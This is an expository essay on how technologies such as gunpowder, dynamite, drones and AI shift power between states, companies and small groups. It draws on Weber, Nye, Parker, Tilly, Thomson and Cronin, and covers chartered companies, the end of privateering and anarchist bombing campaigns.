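# How emerging technologies shift power between states, companies and small groups

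## How technology can move power between states, companies and small groups

Diffusion of power is the movement of power from states as a group to non-state actors, such as companies, insurgent groups, criminal gangs and individuals. International relations scholars study it alongside the older subject of how power passes from one state to another, and technology is among the causes they name most often. A new technology can change who can use force, who controls the things other people depend on, and how much harm a few people can do. Gunpowder, dynamite, nuclear weapons, the Kalashnikov rifle, small drones and computer networks all did some of this, but they did not all favor the same actors. Dynamite gave small groups of conspirators a portable bomb, while nuclear weapons strengthened a handful of governments.

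Many writers on security nonetheless argue that, overall, destructive capability is clearly spreading from states to ever smaller groups, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding this up. Destructive capability here means how much death, damage or disruption an actor could cause if it chose to. Judging their argument requires concepts from sociology, international relations and military theory.

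### The state monopoly on force

The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Robbers and murderers don't end this monopoly as long as people regard only the force that the government uses or permits as rightful. A licensed security guard with a pistol is consistent with the monopoly because the government permits it, while a militia that runs its own courts and checkpoints is an exception to it.

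Weber thought this arrangement was fairly new. In earlier times, according to a fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation*, many kinds of institutions, beginning with the kin group, normally used physical force. The modern state began when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance away from people who had held them in their own right. A ruler has to share power with vassals who own their horses and armour, but not with soldiers he feeds and equips himself. Weber compared the process to the growth of the capitalist firm, which separated craftsmen from their tools. He did not say so, but it follows that a weapon only a treasury can afford makes the monopoly on force easier to build, while one that anyone can buy or make at home works against it.

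The monopoly has gaps today. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) negotiates with armed groups to reach civilians and surveys its delegations about these groups every year. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, reports that about 204 million people, roughly one in forty of the world's population, live in areas that armed groups fully control (74 million) or contest (130 million). Some 85% of the groups do part of a government's work by taxing people, imposing security or providing public services. The population of these areas is 30 million higher than in 2021, according to the ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025). This trend is uncertain because the survey relies on what delegations see on the ground and its methods change. The number of groups fell from over 450 to about 380 in one year, mostly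 because the ICRC refined its counting, had less capacity and saw some groups merge.

### Power transition and power diffusion

The American political scientist Joseph Nye (2011), in *The Future of Power*, defined power as the ability to affect others to get what one wants, whether by coercion, payment or attraction. He distinguished two kinds of shift. Power transition is a shift from some states to others. His example is the recovery of Asia, which produced more than half of the world's output in 1800 and about 20% in 1900, but whose share has risen since Japan's growth after the Second World War. Power diffusion is a shift from states in general to non-state actors.

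Nye attributed the recent diffusion of power to the falling price of computing, which dropped a thousandfold between 1970 and 2000. When he worked at the State Department in the 1970s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph any place on earth at a resolution of one metre, a highly secret ability that cost billions of dollars. By 2011 anyone could see such pictures for free on Google Earth. Nye thought governments were still the most powerful actors, but that many others now had influence too.

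A cheap drone that lets a small country beat a large one moves power between states, but it may not strengthen non-state actors, so evidence of the first shift is not evidence of the second. *Is the information revolution transforming power?* (World Economic Forum, 2013) notes that people in the mid-twentieth century expected computers to produce the central control of George Orwell's *1984*, and warns against predicting political outcomes from the technology alone. Governments also adopt new tools themselves, and they can shut down networks that protesters use. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese government cut off 19 million residents from text messages, international calls and all but a few websites (Nye, *Cyber Power*, 2010).

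### Companies, armed groups and individuals

A non-state actor is any organisation or person that acts in politics or conflict without being a government. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives a similar definition: an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That Security Council resolution aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such actors. The term is very broad. The *Non-State Actors* entry in the UN library's thesaurus points to corporations, guerrillas, mercenaries, civil society and pressure groups. A technology that helps one of these can easily hurt another, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

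Companies have money, skilled staff, and control over products that others rely on. Microsoft, Apple and Google together employed over 150,000 people in 2009, and Nye judged that some transnational corporations had more resources in cyberspace than many governments. But companies also have offices, bank accounts and reputations that a court can reach. Organised armed groups, including criminal gangs, can recruit, tax and sometimes hold territory, but they have to survive the army or police force looking for them. Individuals, alone or in loose networks, have little money but also little to lose. They can be hard to find, but are very vulnerable to a government that finds them.

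In the early days of the internet, a hacker in the Philippines released the "Love Bug" computer virus, which by one estimate caused $15 billion in damage. Cheap networked computers had made companies richer but also more dependent on the technology, and that dependence allowed one person to do so much harm.

Some actors do not fit neatly into one category. Before Russian troops entered Georgia in 2008, pro-Russian websites offered any civilian software and instructions for flooding Georgian sites with traffic. Nye thought the Russian government seemed to have helped the hackers while remaining able to deny involvement. A government that supplies a non-state group with weapons, money or training is a state sponsor, and an attack by a sponsored group may reflect the sponsor's strength more than the group's.

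### Cost, skill, harm and defence

How a technology shifts power between the state and companies or small groups depends mostly on how much the capability costs, how much skill it requires, how much harm it allows, and how much it costs to defend against. Writers who say that a weapon has been "democratised" are usually thinking of its price and don't examine the other three factors.

Price alone can be a misleading guide to who can carry out a cyberattack, because the term covers attacks of very different difficulty. In 2010, by Nye's account, anyone could rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, for a few hundred dollars and use it to knock a website offline. That took little skill and did limited harm. An attack on a military communications system, however, might require a large intelligence agency to break in physically or crack strong encryption. At sea, price still determines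 who can control an ocean. Pirates can raid ships off Somalia, but no non-state actor can afford the carriers and submarines that control requires.

Skill is harder to observe than price because part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that inventions usually travel as devices or blueprints, without the tacit knowledge needed to make them work. His main case is A. Q. Khan, who stole plans for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan took an estimated six years to complete its centrifuge, while programmes that developed a simpler design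 at home took an average of two, so the stolen plans may well have slowed Pakistan down.

The offence–defence balance compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing or withstanding the attack. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, gave the classic version for land war, which is the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. There is no single balance for a whole era. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, tie each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also model mathematically how the balance changes as both sides spend more. Some disagreements about the balance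 are only verbal, because authors also use the phrase to mean the extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes.

### When a cheaper weapon helps the state

A rebel group might spend $100,000 a year on attack drones while a government spends $300,000 a year on interceptors, each of which stops one drone. If a drone costs $10,000 and an interceptor $50,000, the rebels can launch ten drones and the government can stop six, so four get through. If the price of a drone then falls to $2,000, the number that get through depends on the price of interceptors, which may use the same motors, cameras and batteries.

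| | Price of an interceptor | Drones launched | Drones stopped | Drones that get through | Cost to the rebels of landing one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | $50,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 | $70,000 |
| Interceptors become ten times cheaper | $5,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | $122,000 |
| Interceptors become five times cheaper | $10,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 | $62,000 |
| Interceptors stay at the old price | $50,000 | 50 | 6 | 44 | $14,000 |

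In the second row, the state's position improves even though drones are cheaper. The rebels have five times as many drones but cannot hit a target, because they would first have to exhaust sixty interceptors. A single hit would now cost them $122,000, more than their whole budget.

The rebels have still made an absolute gain, because they can do more than before, for instance against a village that has no interceptors. They have not made a relative gain, which would mean doing more compared with their opponents. In the third row, the share of drones that gets through is the same as at the start, 40%, so by that measure the rebels have gained nothing on the government, but five times as many drones hit their targets. The harm to people on the ground depends on the number of hits.

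The example makes defence look easier than it is, because it assumes that every interceptor is in the right place, while real attackers look for gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. Covering the whole border is far more than twice as useful as covering half, because an attacker can go round half a wall. Similarly, a government that can afford sixty interceptors may need six hundred to protect every town.

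A group can gain relative power and still be far behind. Nye thought that in cyberspace the gap between governments and everyone else had narrowed in many instances, but that large governments still had more resources. He wrote that a teenage hacker and a government could both do considerable damage without being equally powerful.

### Open and closed technology

Who gets a technology depends partly on how its makers develop and sell it. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes open from closed technological revolutions. Scientific or military elites can restrict access to closed technology because it needs a lot of capital, is difficult to develop and is classified. Her examples are nuclear weapons and radar. Open technology is available for the public to buy, copy and adapt. It spreads through ordinary commerce, and hobbyists and consumers use it alongside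 professionals. Dynamite and the radio came out of an open period in the late nineteenth century.

A technology can move between the closed and open categories. The internet grew from ARPANET, a network that the US government funded, and Cronin dates Washington's deliberate sharing of many such technologies to around 1993. "Open" and "closed" describe access to a technology and don't directly measure how harmful it is or how much it costs to defend against.

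### The argument in five steps

The claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous can be broken into steps, each of which evidence can support or undermine separately:

1. The capability gets cheaper.
2. It needs less skill.
3. More actors acquire it.
4. Some of them use it.
5. Defence does not keep up.

The first three are enough to show that destructive capability is spreading, but showing that the spread leads to more successful attacks also requires the last two.

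Authors who seem to agree often rely on different steps. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, an early statement of the argument as applied to AI, concentrated on steps 1 and 3. It argued that a few years earlier only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could develop AI-enabled drones, cyberattacks or online influence operations, and that cheap off-the-shelf AI was now making these available to terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has evidence bearing on step 2. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, which is weaker evidence than tests showing that they would.

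*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) emphasizes step 5, arguing that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where defenders have to patch every flaw because an attacker needs only one they missed. This is plausible for those two fields, but the advantage need not be permanent. Nye also thought in 2010 that attackers had the advantage online, because the internet's designers had built it for ease of use rather than security, which engineers could in principle change.

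Gaining access to a technology does not guarantee being able to use it. Montgomery, writing about states and nuclear technology, separates gaining access from putting the technology into production, fitting it into existing systems, and surviving others' countermeasures. Iran and Libya got access through Khan's network but struggled with the later stages. North Korea did better because it chose a superior design and moved quickly to make the parts at home. The spread of the technology also helped the defence against it, because the centrifuges all used the same parts and the trade left a trail that American and British intelligence followed into the network. A small group would presumably find most of these stages harder than Libya did, unless some new tool supplied the missing skill.

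Step 4 does not always follow, because groups that could get a new weapon may prefer an old one. Nye cited a count of 22 terrorist plots disrupted after September 2001, all of which involved explosives or small arms. The plotters could have bought malicious software, but explosives suited their purposes better. In the ICRC's survey, around 90% of armed groups use infantry weapons and explosives, while 12% use aerial weapons such as drones. This preference is less reassuring when a single use of a weapon could do great harm. Whether ten groups or a thousand adopt a weapon matters a great deal if it kills five people at a time, but a single group could cause a catastrophe with a weapon able to kill a million.

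Companies usually gain power in ways that the five steps don't describe. A company can do so without harming anyone, by owning something that governments and armed groups need. It then matters who can make the company grant or refuse access. SWIFT, the private company that coordinates money transfers between banks, used to keep key servers in the United States. When it moved them to Europe, it needed the European Union's permission to give data to the US Treasury for counter-terrorism, and the European Parliament objected.

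## Gunpowder, chartered companies and the state's monopoly on force, 1450–1860

In 1450 European kings shared the use of force with nobles who kept castles and armed retainers, towns that raised militias, and mercenary bands that fought for whoever paid them. By 1860 European governments had taken over nearly all of this violence, at home and abroad. Historians have argued since the 1950s about how much gunpowder contributed to this change.

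### The military revolution

Michael Roberts, a historian at Queen's University Belfast, gave the argument its name, the "military revolution", in a 1955 lecture. He started with a change in tactics between 1560 and 1660, when Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced deep squares of pikemen with thinner lines of soldiers who fired in volleys. These soldiers needed long training, so governments that had paid for it kept them as a standing army after the campaign ended. As standing armies grew, they cost more and needed a larger state to run them.

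Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560–1660: a Myth?*, accepted that armies had grown enormously but gave a different cause, starting with siege guns. French artillery helped drive the English out of most of France in the 1430s and 1440s. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain brought almost 180 siege guns against the strongholds of Granada, and the kingdom, which had held out for centuries, fell quickly. By 1500 every major European state had artillery to use against its neighbours or its own disobedient subjects, so a nobleman who quarrelled with the king could no longer rely on high, thin walls to protect him.

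The attackers' advantage didn't last, because by the 1520s Italian engineers had perfected a fortress with low, thick walls and projecting bastions that guns could not easily break. An attacker now had to surround the town and starve it, which took a vast number of men. Parker attributes the first big rise in army size, in the 1530s, to these sieges. Foot soldiers made the rise possible, because only so many knights could afford a warhorse and armour, while a pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week of his wages. Even so, armies and fortresses had become very expensive.

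William McNeill argued in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982) that the fortresses also helped several rival European states survive and go on competing. Without them, he thought, siege guns might have allowed one ruler to unite Europe, much as they helped large empires form in Asia.

France's army grew from about 40,000 soldiers in the 1470s to 400,000 in the first decade of the 1700s. Spain's grew from 20,000 to 300,000 by the 1630s, but had shrunk to 50,000 by the 1700s. Parker thinks that money, above all, limited the size of armies. No government could pay for a long war out of current taxes, so rulers had to borrow. The Spanish crown spent up to ten years of revenue in advance and still left troops unpaid for months or years, and they regularly mutinied. The Dutch Republic always paid its interest and repaid loans on time. In an emergency it could raise a million florins in two days at 3%,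 and it fought Spain from 1621 to 1648 without a single mutiny. England adopted Dutch methods after 1689 and could then keep 90,000 men fighting overseas for years.

### How war built states

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) explained why all this spending left the state stronger. He distinguished four things that governments do with organised violence: they fight rivals abroad (war making), subdue rivals at home (state making), fight off their supporters' enemies (protection), and collect the means to do all this (extraction).

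Fighting wars, collecting taxes and controlling local lords each made the others easier. A ruler at war needed men, food and money, and to get them he set up tax offices, courts and accounts. The same officials helped him bring local lords under control, which let him collect more tax for the next war. Taxes and debts seldom fell back to their old level in peacetime. Nobody planned the result, since rulers were only trying to beat their competitors. Tilly compared rulers to racketeers when they provoked a foreign threat and then taxed their subjects for protection from it. But where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded legal rights and representative assemblies.

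This was a model, and Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". His account of how kings disarmed the nobility does fit the model. The Tudors broke up the private retinues of the great English lords and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII began systematically destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, on the advice of his minister Richelieu, and the royal monopoly on force took another half-century to become real. French kings had owned guns that could knock down such castles for almost two hundred years by then, so guns alone were clearly not enough, though they may have been necessary.

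### Was it the guns?

Tilly himself rejected artillery as the cause. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that the better cannon of the fifteenth century gave large, centralised states an advantage. Tilly replied that artillery sieges of fortified cities became normal only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when new fortresses were already cancelling that advantage. Naval warfare favoured small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic, and Poland and Russia remained large but loosely organised. He conceded that the cost of the new fortifications helped states with more tax revenue. His objections therefore do not refute much of Parker's argument, which depends on the cost of defence at least as much as on the power of the guns.

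The dates are another difficulty. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* notes that historians generally accept that a military revolution happened but disagree considerably about what it was and when it took place. Professional standing armies, organised in small uniform units, already existed in fifteenth-century Italy. Jeremy Black puts the major changes before 1560 or after 1660, outside the century Roberts chose. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, now dates four developments separately: guns that could smash walls in the 1430s, fortresses that could withstand them in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s, and volley fire supported by field artillery in the 1590s. He compares this to biological evolution in bursts. This is a reasonable way to save the theory, but a change that took 160 years can't explain much about why a particular king gained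 control when he did.

States outside Europe had gunpowder too, and some used it in much the same way. In December 1594 the Dutch commander Willem Lodewijk of Nassau wrote to his cousin Maurice describing how ranks of musketeers could take turns to fire and reload. The following year an Ottoman chronicler described the sultan's janissaries firing by ranks, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s has a woodcut of musketeers doing the same. Parker answers that only the Dutch version led to battles such as Lützen in 1632, where he believes musket volleys decided the outcome for the first time. This gives his critics some support, because if similar weapons and drill had different results in different places, something besides the weapons must explain the difference. Black complains that technological explanations tend to ignore everything else, a criticism that The Forge, an Australian military education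 site, repeats.

Finance is the best candidate for the missing cause. Gunpowder made war more expensive, and a ruler's ability to pay for it depended on his tax collectors and creditors. Parker's own chronology supports this explanation. Armies grew in the 1530s, then stopped growing for about four decades because no government could organise, pay and supply a larger force. Growth resumed in the 1580s, alongside a wave of administrative reform.

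Gunpowder also produced a cheap weapon, the musket, which George Orwell later counted among the weapons that favour ordinary people. Farmers and townsmen who could never have afforded a siege train could own muskets, and in 1775 American colonists used them against the British army. But early muskets were slow to load and inaccurate, so they worked best when many men fired together, which took practice. A Dutch manual of 1607 divided the handling of a musket into 42 numbered positions. Publishers translated and pirated it across Europe, so the method spread easily. Armies also learned from their enemies. The Swedes won the battle of Breitenfeld with volley fire in 1631, and fourteen months later their opponents used it against them at Lützen. Rebels could read the manual too, but they also had to feed several thousand men while they drilled. For most of this period, the musket probably helped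 governments more than their opponents.

### Violence for hire

Governments that couldn't afford enough force of their own hired or licensed it. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson, 1994) describes a world in which people bought and sold military power across borders with little concern for nationality. In the eighteenth century, foreigners made up between 25% and 60% of the main European standing armies. The German state of Hesse-Cassel rented out its army for decades, and its ruler called the troops "our Peru", after the source of Spain's silver. Parker cites an estimate that some 300 contractors were raising soldiers in Germany in the early 1630s. The greatest of them, Albrecht von Wallenstein, supplied whole armies to the Holy Roman Emperor and held so much land that people suspected him of founding his own state.

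At sea, governments licensed privateers, privately owned warships that attacked enemy trade in wartime and kept some or all of what they took. A licence cost the treasury almost nothing. Francis Drake's raid on Peru repaid his backers, including Elizabeth I, 47 times over. Privateering later became a weapon of weaker naval powers. In the American War of Independence, 792 privateers captured or destroyed about 600 British ships, and insurance rates reached 30% for ships in convoy and 50% for those sailing alone. One historian Thomson cites believed these losses did more to defeat Britain than any battle. Another pointed out that privateers were almost useless against the Royal Navy, which continued to move troops freely between American ports.

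Rulers also liked private violence because they could disown it. James I's advisers told him that if the Virginia Company's settlement in America failed, it would be "but the attempt of private gentlemen", and if it succeeded he could claim the benefit. Spain could never be sure whether it was dealing with a crime or an act of war.

Chartered companies had the widest powers. In 1602 the Dutch state authorised its East India Company to build forts, enlist soldiers, make treaties and wage defensive war. Some investors in the earlier trading ventures sold their shares, saying they had joined to trade peacefully. Military items soon made up 50% to 70% of the company's yearly spending on voyages.

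### The English East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave its merchants the sole right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. A new charter in 1661 allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, build forts, and try civil and criminal cases. These powers were of little use against a strong opponent. When the company interfered with Mughal shipping in 1688, the emperor seized its trading posts and attacked Bombay, and the company had to pay a heavy fine for peace.

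The East India Company's armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay began as a handful of guards. According to the National Army Museum in London, they grew from the 1740s as the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. *Recruitment and Reform in the East India Company Army, 1760–1800* (2014) says the company was mainly commercial until French competition and Indian politics drew it into ruling territory. In 1757 the company overthrew the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, where two of his generals had agreed to keep their large forces out of the fighting. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of its troops beat nearly 40,000. The museum attributes the company's victories to its troops' European training and weapons. That is plausible for Buxar, but Plassey owed at least as much to the bargain with the generals.

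In 1765 the company made its decisive gain when the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, its commander, expected a clear profit of about £1.65 million a year. Like Tilly's kings, the company could now use taxes to pay soldiers who would win it more taxpayers. By Thomson's figures, it had 9,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers under European officers) in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782. That was more than the army England had sent abroad at the start of the century, which had astonished Europe.

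The company fought four wars with Mysore in southern India, the last in 1799, and defeated the leading princes of the Maratha confederacy between 1803 and 1805. *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War* (Pemble, 2009) argues that the Maratha war confirmed the British as heirs to the Mughals. The company then took parts of Nepal and Burma, and it added the Punjab through two wars with the Sikhs, dated to 1845–49 in the World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*. The company's army had just under 200,000 Indian troops in 1837, according to *Sahib*, a history of the British soldier in India. On the eve of the rebellion of 1857, Indian forces under British command numbered about 311,000, including some 39,000 military police and various local contingents. No technology company today has a force like this, which was roughly twice the size of Britain's own regular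 army.

A business had become a great military power in an age when war was supposed to be something only states could afford. Costly warfare favoured whoever could tax and borrow, and in much of India that was the company. It was never independent of Britain, however. The Royal Navy patrolled Indian waters to keep out its competitors, its directors lived in London under British law, and its charter needed renewing. It also ran short of money. Conquest cost more than Clive had expected, and by 1772 the company could not pay its debts. Parliament then took control in stages:

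- **1773:** It lent the company £1.4 million, created a governor-general in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their political and military correspondence.
- **1784:** It set up a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the company's civil, military and revenue affairs.
- **1813:** It opened trade with India to other British merchants but left the company its monopoly on tea and trade with China.
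- **1833:** It ended that monopoly and the company's commercial business, leaving it to govern India on behalf of the Crown.
- **1853:** It renewed the company's powers without a fixed term and opened its civil service to competitive examination.
- **1858:** It transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown.

For 74 years, ministers supervised the company's policy while the company kept its army. The state took full control only after the company's Bengal troops mutinied in 1857 and the mutiny grew into a much wider rebellion.

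### Why governments stopped licensing violence

Thomson argues that private violence ended because governments could not control what they had authorised. Privateers turned to piracy, mercenaries risked dragging their home countries into foreign wars, and chartered companies fought one another and occasionally their own governments. The pressure to end these practices came mostly from other governments, and the public often resisted it. Governments dealt with each practice when it caused a diplomatic crisis, and the state's monopoly on force beyond its borders was the unintended result.

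Her account of mercenaries centers on an episode in 1793, when France was at war with Britain and the French minister in Charleston, South Carolina, began commissioning Americans as privateers. Britain protested. The American government wanted to stay out of the war, and Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, told the French that granting military commissions on American soil infringed American sovereignty. In 1794 Congress passed a Neutrality Act that made it illegal to enlist in a foreign army, or recruit for one, while in the United States. By 1938, 49 countries had passed permanent laws restricting foreign military service. Governments that claimed sole authority over their citizens' use of force abroad were now also held responsible for it.

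Privateering ended through a bargain. Britain had the largest navy and the most merchant ships, so it had the most to fear from privateers. Smaller naval powers wanted Britain to stop seizing enemy goods from neutral vessels. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, Britain agreed to stop those seizures in exchange for the other signatories giving up privateering. Of the 46 states invited to join, 42 had done so by March 1858.

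Thomson argues that no dominant power dictated these changes, which seems right for the neutrality laws but less so for the 1856 ban on privateering. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, told Queen Victoria that the ban would suit Britain because the Royal Navy could do whatever privateers did. Economic change probably helped too, since permanent navies could protect merchant ships and trade was moving away from the old monopolies, which made plunder less attractive. But privateers were still dangerous enough to worry British ministers in the 1850s, so no new weapon had made them obsolete.

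The United States refused to sign unless the agreement also protected private property at sea. It offered to sign in 1861, when the Confederacy began to commission privateers and Washington hoped to have them treated as pirates. Britain and France had already recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent and would not agree. In its war with Spain in 1898, the United States promised to follow the ban anyway, and neither side used privateers.

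## Dynamite and the first wave of modern terrorism, 1867–1920

The Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mines, tunnels and railways, and anyone could buy it. Over the next half-century, Russian revolutionaries, Irish nationalists and anarchists used it and other explosives to attack governments. Those governments had only recently taken organised violence out of private hands; the Declaration of Paris had ended most privateering in 1856. Writers who argue that cheap commercial products can arm small groups often cite these campaigns as a precedent.

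### An explosive for miners

Before dynamite, Nobel's customers had to choose between gunpowder, which was relatively weak, and nitroglycerine, which was much stronger but could explode while being carried. Nobel experimented in a shed behind the family home in Stockholm and found a way to make nitroglycerine stable enough to transport. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) describes dynamite as the first high explosive that was both stable and safe to detonate.

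Armies had little use for dynamite because they mainly wanted long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that, as Boyd Brown explains in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), the scholarly network H-Diplo's set of reviews of Cronin's book *Power to the People*. Small groups therefore learned to use dynamite as a weapon before armies did. The attacks kept surprising the authorities because their own experts had never built such weapons, according to Hammes's *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020).

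Nobel tried to keep control of his invention by patenting it and building factories around the world, but competitors soon sold their own mixtures. Cronin counts as many as 125 varieties. Customers could buy explosives at a hardware store or by post, and in Oregon dynamite cost 36 cents a pound. Governments were slow to restrict it, even after a run of accidents and attacks, because railway and mining companies needed it for tunnels and coal, and strict controls would have hurt their countries' economies.

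Cronin's data on 1,291 reported bombings suggest that local supply mattered. According to Hammes, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), reviewing *Power to the People*, gives 200 miles for most of the attacks in Europe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers almost as much area as Great Britain, and the factories were presumably in industrial regions, which also had the big cities and labour disputes that produced bombers.

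### The bombing campaigns

Revolutionaries had advocated and tried this kind of violence before dynamite existed. UNODC's *Terrorism in the nineteenth century* (2018) credits the German radical Karl Heinzen with being the first to advocate violence by individuals, even mass murder, for political change. In January 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini tried to assassinate Napoleon III with bombs that killed eight people and injured 142, a toll that few of the later dynamite attacks matched.

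The Russian group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") hoped that killing the tsar would lead to a constitution. An attempt in December 1879 failed, but in March 1881 the group killed Alexander II with bombs in St Petersburg. The bombs were reliable only within about a metre, according to a history quoted in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009). The attackers therefore had to get very close and could expect to die or be captured. The new tsar, Alexander III, granted no constitution, abandoned his father's plans for limited reform and gave the police more power.

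The Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, hoped that bombs in Britain would provoke a rebellion in Ireland, but none followed. Jensen thinks they probably ran the first modern terrorist campaign. They disagreed among themselves about attacking civilians. In 1867 they accidentally killed people with gunpowder at Clerkenwell in London. During their main dynamite campaign, from 1881 to 1885, a bombing on the London Underground in October 1883 injured 70 people, as Jensen notes in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*. Parliament had passed a law against the criminal use of explosives six months earlier.

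Anarchists wanted to abolish the state. Some believed in "propaganda by the deed", the idea that an act of revolt would teach and inspire more people than a speech, and a revolutionary congress in London endorsed it in 1881. Bantman (2019), in *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*, stresses that it began as a theory of insurrection and that its supporters were always a minority of anarchists. Many of the movement's thinkers disapproved of violence or were ambivalent about it. Kassel (2009), in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement*, describes the attackers as mostly social outsiders, poor and in psychological distress. Exceptions included Émile Henry, a well-educated young man who bombed the Café Terminus in Paris in 1894.

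Anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist movement has. They killed the best-known victims without bombs, stabbing President Carnot of France and Empress Elisabeth of Austria, and shooting King Umberto of Italy, President McKinley of the United States and two Spanish prime ministers. Jensen concludes that daggers and pistols worked better than bombs for assassination, while bombs were deadlier for bystanders. In 1906 an anarchist threw a bomb at King Alfonso XIII of Spain, missed him, and killed people in the crowd.

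In April 1919 American anarchists mailed thirty bombs to officials, and that June they set off explosions at officials' homes in seven cities at almost the same time. The deadliest single attack of the wave came on 16 September 1920, when a large dynamite bomb exploded on Wall Street. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, an Italian immigrant and anarchist, of the bombing. Jensen gives 33 dead and more than 200 injured, Bantman 38 dead, and Stiles 40. No terrorist attack in the United States killed more people until the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

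### Few deaths, great fear

Jensen has counted the victims of anarchist bombs, guns and daggers more carefully than anyone else. His later total, which Bantman reports, is higher than his first partly because it covers two more years and includes attacks only alleged to be anarchist.

| Place and period | Deaths | Anarchists' share |
|---|---|---|
| World except Russia, 1880–1914 | At least 160 | All |
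| World except Russia, 1878–1914 (later count) | More than 200 | All, real or alleged |
| Russia, 1906–1907 | About 4,000 | At least half, by one historian's estimate |
| United States, July 1914–September 1920 | 52 to 62 | All, including 8 bombers killed by their own bombs |
| Barcelona, 1919–1923 | More than 700 | Roughly half |

Outside Russia, anarchists killed five or six people a year before the First World War. In Russia, where the revolution of 1905 had temporarily broken the central government's authority, they killed perhaps a thousand a year. In Barcelona, gunmen working for employers and the authorities fought gunmen from the anarchist unions in something close to a civil war. The death toll depended far more on whether the government was already losing control than on access to dynamite, which was on sale in quiet countries as well as violent ones.

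People feared terrorism far more than the number of deaths justified. Newspapers presented unrelated attacks, many of which had nothing to do with anarchism, as a single worldwide conspiracy. British officials called Indian nationalists anarchists, and in 1898 the German emperor stayed away from Egypt because he feared Italian anarchists living there. Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy exploited the fear to pass laws that they later used against socialist parties, which did not support terrorism.

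### The theory of lethal empowerment

Cronin developed her theory of "lethal empowerment" to help predict which new technologies will become popular tools for political violence. She begins with her distinction between closed and open technology. In a closed period, experts gradually improve existing weapons. In an open one, companies look for as many customers as possible, and hobbyists combine products in ways the inventors never planned. Cronin says open technologies "diffuse", whereas weapons such as nuclear bombs "proliferate".

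Small groups seldom use the most advanced technology, in her view. They take something common and find a new use for it. Hammes lists the features that she thinks they look for:

- it is accessible, cheap and simple to use;
- it is easy to carry and to hide;
- it is effective, and useful in many different settings;
- it belongs to a cluster of technologies that magnify its effects;
- it has symbolic power;
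- people can put it to unexpected uses.

A weapon with these features can help a small group recruit people, reach distant targets and coordinate its actions, even if the weapon is far inferior to anything an army owns.

Dynamite was cheap and portable, and miners everywhere knew how to handle it. It arrived around the same time as telegraph cables, steamships and mass-market newspapers, which carried news of bombings and the bombers' causes around the world. Anarchists celebrated dynamite in print, and novelists made the "dynamite novel" a genre. Cronin thinks dynamite started the first global wave of modern terrorism, and her data include bombings in 52 countries, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of her book *Power to the People*.

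Dynamite fits less well on ease of use and effectiveness. About one in seven of the people killed by anarchist explosives in the United States between 1914 and 1920 was a bomber. The revolver was also cheap, portable and easy to hide, and it killed more heads of state than dynamite did. But dynamite had a symbolic power that the revolver lacked, which may be why people remember the anarchist as a bomb-thrower.

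Cronin developed the theory partly from the history of dynamite, so its good fit with that history is not independent evidence for it. A better test is her comparison with explosives that terrorists used less widely, such as guncotton, gelignite and ballistite. A theory about the features of weapons should also explain why terrorists used these less.

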